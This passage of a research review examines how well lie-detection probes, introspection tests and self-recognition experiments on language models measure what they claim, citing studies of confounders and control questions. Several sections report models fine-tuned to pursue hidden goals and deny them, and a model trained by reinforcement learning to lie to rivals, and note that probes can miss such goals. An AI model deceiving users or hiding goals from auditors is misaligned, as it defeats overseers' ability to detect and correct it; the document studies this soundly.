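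| Zou RepE | instruction to be truthful or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | honest or deceptive reply by a character with a motive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | instruction to be honest or deceptive, then the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Cundy DolusChat | true or false answer to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| Marks/Bürger Truth | true or false statement, no chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
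| Marks/Bürger Lie | true or false statement in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| MacDiarmid CP | "yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | "yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |

The Did-You-Lie probe is the clearest case. It ranked the same answers almost perfectly after the assistant prompt (0.991) but mostly in the wrong order after the character prompt (0.328). Both conditions use inserted answers that the model would not have written under the prompt it was given, so inserted text alone can't explain the failure.

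Scores hardly changed between the first two conditions for DolusChat and Marks/Bürger Lie, two probes whose training examples shared a prompt. This fits the suspicion that the other probes had learned something about the prompt. But a shared training prompt did not prevent low scores on every model. On Gemma 4 31B, the Marks/Bürger Lie probe scored only 0.215 when both answers followed the character prompt.

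### Three suspected confounders

A true answer from a conspiracy theorist is unusual in several ways. The model is unlikely to produce it, it contradicts what the character believes, and it disobeys the instruction to play the character. von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test set for each of these confounders, with the true answer always on the "wrong" side:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, a false answer is much more likely than a true one.
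- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and explains that her answer may agree or disagree with this belief. The true answer is 42.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is 13 in round brackets, and the false one is 11 in square brackets. Other examples require round brackets, so a preference for one shape would not solve the test.

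| Probe | Likelihood, Llama | Persona belief, Llama | Compliance, Llama | Compliance, Gemma 3 | Compliance, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.074 | 0.285 |
| Zou RepE | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.113 | 0.795 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
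| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.514 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| MacDiarmid CP | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.492 | 0.970 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.082 | 0.551 |

With Llama, every probe but one scored below 0.4 on the compliance test. The exception scored 0.956, but it had already ranked ordinary true and false answers in the wrong order (0.196), so it may also follow compliance, with the sign reversed. Most of these probes rated a wrong sum in the right brackets as more honest than a right sum in the wrong brackets.

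However, the compliance scores do not predict which probes fail with the characters. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score on Llama (0.032) but the highest score of all the earlier probes when both answers followed the character prompt (0.901). The model may represent obeying a rule about brackets differently from staying in character. On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe had a compliance score of 0.989 with the same training data, so the training data alone do not determine which shortcut a probe learns.

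#### A repaired training set

The researchers then trained a probe on data that separated truth from compliance and likelihood. They started with simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated. They added questions that came with an instruction to answer incorrectly. One prompt, for example, tells the model to answer "No" to everything and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, with "Yes" labeled honest even though it disobeys the instruction. The model would almost never answer "Yes", because it gives the false answer a probability above 99%. These questions made up a third of the training examples, so a probe that relied on compliance would often be wrong in training.

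On Llama, this probe scored 0.980 with each answer under its own prompt, 0.976 with both under the character prompt, and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those two confounders. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. A version without the chemical statements scored 0.975, so the improvement over the Marks/Bürger Lie probe (0.885) seems to come from the questions with contrary instructions.

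The repaired probe did worst with characters from well-documented fictional worlds. Its score for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. On Gemma 3 it was also slightly less accurate overall than the DolusChat probe when both answers were under the character prompt (0.900 against 0.934).

The strongest evidence that the list of confounders is incomplete comes from Gemma 4. On that model, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000 on the test for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance. It also scored 1.000 with each answer under its own prompt, but 0.171 with both under the character prompt. The probe must have relied on something that correlates positively with truth in all the other tests and negatively in this one. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain to be found. A probe that passes every test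 for a known shortcut, including their own probe, might therefore still fail on a confounder that nobody has tested.

### False statements without deception

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, used another way to separate deception from the features that usually accompany it. They wrote prompts that make a model produce false or deceptive-looking text without trying to fool anyone, and labelled all the answers honest. AUC can't be calculated with only one class, so they reported how often a probe wrongly flagged an answer. They tested two probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play.

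Both probes flagged 87–100% of answers when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting a lie as an actor in rehearsal. They flagged less than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a lie. Reciting and translating both reproduce a lie from another conversation, so the content of the lie can't fully explain the difference. The role-play in the recital prompt may be a cause, but the prompts also differ in length and format, and the translations are in Spanish.

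The role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers from a medieval peasant with outdated beliefs, while the instruction probe flagged only 4%. Both probes flagged few answers from an alien newly arrived on Earth, but this may mean little. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood to flag. They caution that their findings may not apply to other probes or models.

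### When truth and compliance are the same label

In some training sets, truth and compliance agree on every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true bit is then always the same as the answer the game prescribes. Training a "truth probe" and training a "prescribed-answer probe" are the same calculation on the same labels, and they yield the same probe. In conversations with rivals the two labels are opposites, so

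AUC for the true bit + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1.

The training data can't determine which of the two labels the probe will follow there.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. The first probe had detected the prescribed answer or something close to it. Its score alone could be misread as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

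The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also contains the secret bit, so the probe may just read a copy the model has retained. Jayabahu does not claim that perfect aliasing caused the failures of earlier lie detectors.

In another experiment, two probes differed only in the wording of the prompt used in training. Both were right about every held-out conversation with an ally, but when they were tested on one set of conversations between Llama-3.1-8B and a rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A perfect score on honest conversations therefore doesn't show how well a probe will do when the model lies.

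### Probes that carry over to new kinds of falsehood

Better training data may solve much of the problem. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 types of situation and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. They balanced honest and dishonest examples and controlled for text length and number of messages. In most of the transcripts, the model gives an honest or dishonest first answer, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model says yes or no. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one. When all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the "yes" or "no" reveals the label on its own, so a probe has to combine the two, as in an exclusive-or.

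Almost all the training lies contradict something in the transcript or a well-known fact. The researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. One test used models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. In one comparison of such identical denials, a probe had an AUC of 0.995, which would be impossible for a classifier given only the text.

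The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight fine-tuned models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers argue that the last model may not believe it has the hidden goal, and its AUC rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the hidden behaviour. A simple alternative is to ask the model whether it responded truthfully and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies. This did about as well as the probes, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the best probes. The models therefore carry usable information about their own falsehoods, but a trained probe may not be necessary to read it.

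The probes also detected false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions, with AUCs of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The true and false answers differ in wording, so the probes might have responded partly to the style of official statements. The hidden-goal test is stronger evidence because it largely removes such differences.

These results do not contradict those of von Klinski and colleagues, because none of these tests includes both true and false answers under a prompt that calls for the false one. They do show that probes do not always fail. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, also found substantial transfer in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on uninstructed lies had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed lies. Probes trained on instructed lies had an AUC of at most 0.918 on uninstructed lies, compared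 with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on uninstructed lies. Performance dropped more when the probe had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. A probe trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications as fabrications.

#### Whether probes detect intent

Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes trained with opposing instructions detect an intention to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. They reason that the choice of statements should have mattered more if the probes had learned about the statements' content.

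This is good evidence against a shortcut in the content, but not against one in the instructions, because changing the prompt would also matter most to a probe that had merely learned to recognise it. In a second experiment, which bears more directly on intent, the researchers wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and tested each probe on new examples of every type. The probe for a given type ranked among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. So the probes respond to differences between kinds of deception, although many of them also detected several other kinds.

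On a set of questions that pressured models to lie about known facts, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374. In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When it truthfully admitted a fault, the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe that detected failure to comply with the assigned role would make the same error.

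### What counts as a lie

Researchers can build a test set on which the easier test and the target task give different answers only if they agree on what the target is. A common definition of lying is stating something one believes to be false, but it is unclear what a model believes while it plays a role. von Klinski and colleagues use the beliefs of the default assistant. They asked each question five times under the assistant prompt and kept it only if the model's answers agreed with the facts. Any later answer that contradicts those answers counts as a lie, even when the model is playing a sincere flat-earther. They chose this definition for a practical reason, which is that a user receives the same false information whatever produced it.

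Other definitions give different verdicts on the same answers:

| Answer | Contradicts the assistant's belief | Contradicts the role's belief | Meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theorist claims that the Moon landing was staged | yes | no | no |
| The same character states that the landing was real | no | yes | unclear |
| A sarcastic reply calls the Mona Lisa unknown | yes | yes | no |
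| A spokesperson denies a fault that the company knows about | yes | yes | yes |

A probe that flags sarcasm is wrong if the target is intent to deceive, but right if the target is false statements. The choice of target matters even more in the condition where both answers follow the character prompt. Every answer there that contradicts the assistant's belief agrees with the character's, so switching the target changes each AUC to 1 minus its original value. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUC on Llama would go from 0.328 to 0.672, and the repaired probe's from 0.976 to 0.024.

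The assistant's beliefs are also hard to separate from the facts. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so its beliefs match the facts throughout their data, and a probe for what it believes would get the same score as a probe for what is true. Separating the two would require questions to which the assistant consistently gives the same wrong answer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the transcript clearly establishes it, the model states it once a pressure to lie is removed, or the model needed to learn it to do well in training. They also built a case in which belief seems to depend on the role. They trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave like the original model with free users. Their probe separated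 false denials to business customers from honest denials with an AUC of 0.997. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the AUC was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials.

The model's weights were the same in both cases. One could call the second result a missed lie or, as the researchers suggest, a correct reading of a role that "believes" it has no such goal. Either way, an auditor who uses the probe to look for hidden goals may miss a harmful one if it belongs to a role that is inactive during the audit.

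## Control questions and changes to the input

Researchers can also test what a particular model relies on by changing one thing and watching its answers. For example, they can apply the same manipulation to the model but ask a control question, whose answer the manipulation should not affect. If that answer shifts just as much, the original result is no evidence that the model solves the target task.

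### Asking a model about an injected thought

Control questions are especially important in research on introspection, where the target task is to report on one's own internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published in October 2025, describes the main experiment:

1. Record the model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that represents the concept.
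2. Add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model processes a prompt.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false positives.

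The model could give the same answers by solving an easier test. Adding a vector may push it towards "yes" whatever the question. The lack of false positives does not rule this out, because the push occurs only when a vector is injected. The model may also react to anything unusual, whether or not someone has changed its activations. Injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that says "yes" for another reason may still name the right concept.

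#### A push towards "yes"

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026, first released in December 2025), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues measured this push in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths, asked the model to answer YES or NO, and recorded its raw score (logit) for YES minus its raw score for NO. Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a clear preference for NO, and they counted any rise above that level as a detection. By this measure, accuracy was 97.3% for the strongest injection at the first layer.

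They then repeated the injections with control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" In the setting with 97.3% accuracy, the difference rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the control questions. The detection difference started at −3.96, so it stayed below zero and the model still favoured NO on average. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and the detection shift minus the control shift averaged −0.01. The average matters more, because the correlation would also be close to 1 if the detection shifts were always twice as large as the control shifts.

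The same model did well on a question where a push towards "yes" could not produce the right answer. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one it was. They injected each sentence in turn, so a preference for certain sentences or positions could not help. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only for injections in early layers. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy.

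The answer therefore carries information about the location of the injection. But the model might pick a sentence with distorted activations whatever the question. Asking it which sentence is the most important, with the same injections, would test this.

Reversing the injection provides further evidence against the idea that it simply pushes the model toward "yes". If detection depended on one direction in activation space that promotes "yes", adding a vector and subtracting it would have opposite effects, so at most one could trigger a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this on Gemma 3 27B with vectors for the difference between two concepts that the model often detected. For 23.3% of these pairs, adding and subtracting the vector each triggered a report.

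#### Control questions that resemble the original

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, up to 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and up to 31.7% of Llama's reported an injection. No answers reported one when nothing was injected, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

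Injection hardly changed the answers to most plain factual questions, so Lederman and Mahowald wrote control questions with the same structure as the detection prompt. Under one strong injection, Qwen answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The setup thus produces some false "yes" answers by itself, although reports of an injected thought were more common, at 30–60%.

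Comparing percentages can mislead, because the same push affects some questions more than others. If the score for "yes" starts 4 below the score for "no", a push of 4 raises the probability of "yes" from 2% to 50%. If it starts 8 below, the same push raises the probability only to 2%. So a push that changes the answer to a plausible question may not change the answer to an absurd one. Measurements inside the two models partly address this. On the plain questions, injection mostly lowered the odds of "yes", but on the detection question it raised them in the middle layers even when the model finally answered "no".

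Another control asked whether a different model had received an injection. Qwen had no information about this, yet at many layers it said "yes" about as often as it did about itself. At other layers it said "yes" much more often about itself, and in an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen into a similarly long prompt, it said "yes" about as rarely as it did about the other model, and they lost confidence in their interpretation. With short prompts for both questions, a gap often remained. Ideally, a control question differs from the original only in whether the manipulation should affect the answer.

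#### Detecting an injection without its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something happened but not what it was. In 74.8% of the 4,733 cases where Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept less often if the injection was in later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in an answer than wrong ones. These results fit the explanation that continued injection eventually pushes the model to talk about the concept.

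The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem because the grading counted loosely related words as correct, which left few near misses among them. Even with this generous grading, Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The injection could therefore affect later answers only through the stored results of that part. The model had to choose the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Because the answer was a number, a tendency to produce a word such as "death" would not directly help the model choose correctly.

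The researchers measured success by mutual information, the amount by which the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Random choices give 0 bits and perfect ones give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Learning which half of the list contains the concept would give roughly 1 bit. The result was 0.61 bits with a plain description of the experiment, and 1.05 bits when the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier states. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, measured at layer 62 of 64. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

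A push towards "yes" could not produce this result, nor could a general sense of something unusual. But the injected pattern may persist in the stored results and make the matching entry on the list seem more relevant. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their design does not rule this out. They also note that the choices were most informative where yes-or-no detection was at chance.

Their control questions show why a question with an obvious answer is a weak control. The shift was less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with unambiguous answers that the model knew, but up to 25.8 points for questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The detection question shifted by up to 39.1 points, but under several prompts it shifted less than these confusing questions.

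#### Reacting to anything unusual

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models could tell injections from other unusual conditions. They added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, but they often reported an injected thought in these new trials too. When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama still chose the injection disproportionately often, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The models' earlier success is therefore consistent with a reaction to anything unusual.

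This does not prove that the models lack introspection. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, so the model could correctly detect an unusual preoccupation but misidentify its cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also argue that a model's answers alone can't show whether it introspects. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size might detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own state.

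They also used a blind baseline to examine an earlier kind of introspection experiment. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activations and found that the model could predict a new sentence's group from labelled examples. Simple classifiers given only the words' input representations did at least as well, so the task does not require access to internal states.

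### Recognising one's own text

In self-recognition experiments, a model has to identify text that it wrote. An easier test is to choose the best text. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) showed ten models a question with two, three or five answers, one of which was the model's own. They had removed answers that named a model or its developer. Some models chose their own answers more often than chance, but the pattern of choices suggests a reason other than self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A score that far below 50% shows that GPT-3.5 could tell the answers apart but used a criterion other than authorship. As a control question, the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, and the overall pattern was the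 same.

Showing a model one text at a time removes the direct comparison. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which of ten models had written a text, and they were right about 10% of the time, which is the chance level. When asked whether they had written the text themselves, most of the models rarely said "yes", and most scored below the 90% they would have gotten by always answering "no".

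St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models and found that results depended on the format and the kind of text. When a model had to choose between two texts, how often it recognised its own text closely matched how often it preferred it. Differences in preference accounted for 61–89% of the variance in recognition, depending on the kind of text.

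A regression also gave some evidence of recognition beyond this. It estimated each model's accuracy against opponents with the same public rating. In the main two-text format, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and for 17 of them the 95% interval excluded 50%. But a model may value its own style more than the public does, so equal ratings don't fully remove the quality cue. When the researchers trained three models to recognise their own text, the models generally came to prefer it more too, so the correlation between recognition and preference doesn't show which causes the other.

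Familiarity is another possible cue. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models make more confident predictions after text they wrote than after text from other models, even when all the models write as pirates. The paper suggests that both the likelihood of the text and its familiarity from training contribute to the difference.

Using identical text removes differences in quality and style. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same message in a conversation as the model's own turn, the user's turn or a system message. Models recognised their own messages only if their activations contained a mark of the speaker's role, and replacing a few components of that mark removed the recognition in every model tested this way. This is good evidence about how models identify their own turns, but that is a different task from recognising their own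 writing, because the chat format labels each turn and a model can succeed by tracking the labels.

### Editing a suspected cue

If the suspected cue is visible in the input, researchers can add or remove it and count how many of the classifier's answers change. The edit must not change the correct answer. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on data in which the pictures of cars had a 4 × 4 pixel patch. Adding the patch to test pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a classifier trained without the patch. The comparison is necessary because any edit can change some answers.

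Further training on ordinary pictures of cars and on pictures of other things with the patch lowered the share of changed answers to about 10%. Training on the same pictures without the patch lowered it by only 8.7 percentage points. More than half of the improvement therefore came from breaking the link between the patch and the label.

Counting changed answers can miss a shortcut when several cues agree. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature. Suppose the target feature contributes 1 to the score of the right answer and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers the total to 1, so the answer stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which makes the answer wrong. A test that edits one cue at a time and counts changed answers would find no reliance on either shortcut. Measuring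 the score would reveal both, because each edit lowers it by 1.6. In an experiment with eight overlapping cues, counting changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while measuring the score found all eight.

#### Searching for unknown cues

These tests require researchers to suspect a cue, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their method does not discover unknown errors. Alavi automated the search in four steps:

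1. An image model describes pictures that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and pictures that it confidently gets right.
2. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses about the context, such as a particular background.
3. An editing program adds or removes the suspected cue.
4. The search keeps a hypothesis if the edit changes the classifier's score more than irrelevant edits do.

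The search found the known shortcuts on four of five image datasets under a lenient scoring rule and on two under a strict one. Both rules used keywords fixed in advance. The strict rule mostly rejected plural forms, so the lenient result is probably more accurate.

The results depended heavily on the choice of irrelevant edits for comparison. When the comparison used simple pixel changes, the search also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It confirmed none of the placebo edits when the comparison used similar placebos instead, but Alavi added that comparison only after seeing the first results.

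Finding a cue was easier than editing it. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, retraining with the generated edits did not improve accuracy on the worst group (42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training). Edits can also damage the object the classifier should recognise. In another method, a network that learned to make its own edits painted over the object, but an automatic check still accepted 79–92% of these edits. If the classifier changes its answer after such an edit, the change is not evidence of a shortcut.

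Even when a search finds a cue, the training data alone can't show whether that cue is a shortcut. Alavi notes that two different causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will remain reliable.

### Looking inside the network

A heatmap colours each part of an input by how strongly it influences the model's output. Researchers can use it to choose what to edit, such as a highlighted corner of an X-ray. But it doesn't show which property of a highlighted region matters. A bright spot over a lung could reflect pneumonia or a chest tube. Some cues, such as the overall brightness of a scan or the length of a text, have no single location. Researchers still have to edit the input to test any explanation a heatmap suggests.

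Tracing a model's internal mechanisms can show whether it has learned something useful for the target task but another process overrides it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with the same prompt without the negation. For each of 648 pairs, they compared the model's scores for two answers, one correct with the negation and the other correct without it. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which adding the negation shifts the scores toward the answer that is now correct, even if the wrong answer still scores higher.

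| Model | Accuracy without negation | Accuracy with negation | Sensitivity | Accuracy with negation, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

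The sensitivity shows that the models respond to the negation, even though their accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The shift is often too small to overcome the association between, say, "amphibian" and "frog". Zhou and colleagues also switched off attention, the part of the network that brings in information from earlier words, in the later layers (last column). Accuracy rose by 8–21 percentage points, so late attention helped to produce the shortcut answers. They chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, which may overstate the improvement, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

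Finding a feature inside a model does not show that the model uses it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives an example from the injection experiments. The researchers broke down part of Gemma 3 27B's activity into features and calculated how strongly each one pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no". They then reset the strongest features to the values they had without an injection. Resetting the top "no" features lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, but resetting the top 200 "yes" features made no meaningful difference. Copying the "yes" features' values into trials without an injection produced almost no reports. The "yes" features would have seemed a natural explanation of the model's reports if the researchers had only calculated the push.

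The researchers traced a mechanism in which an injection activates many weak features in earlier layers, and these suppress the features that normally produce a "no". Many of the "no" features are also active in negative answers to other questions, so the mechanism does not rule out a general push towards "yes". Researchers still need control questions to test for one.

An intervention that has little effect is not conclusive either. Resetting the highest-ranked weak features lowered detection only modestly, but resetting all the weak features that suppress the main "no" feature roughly doubled that feature's activity. There are hundreds of thousands of these weak features, so the remaining ones can compensate for those the researchers reset, as overlapping cues in an image can.
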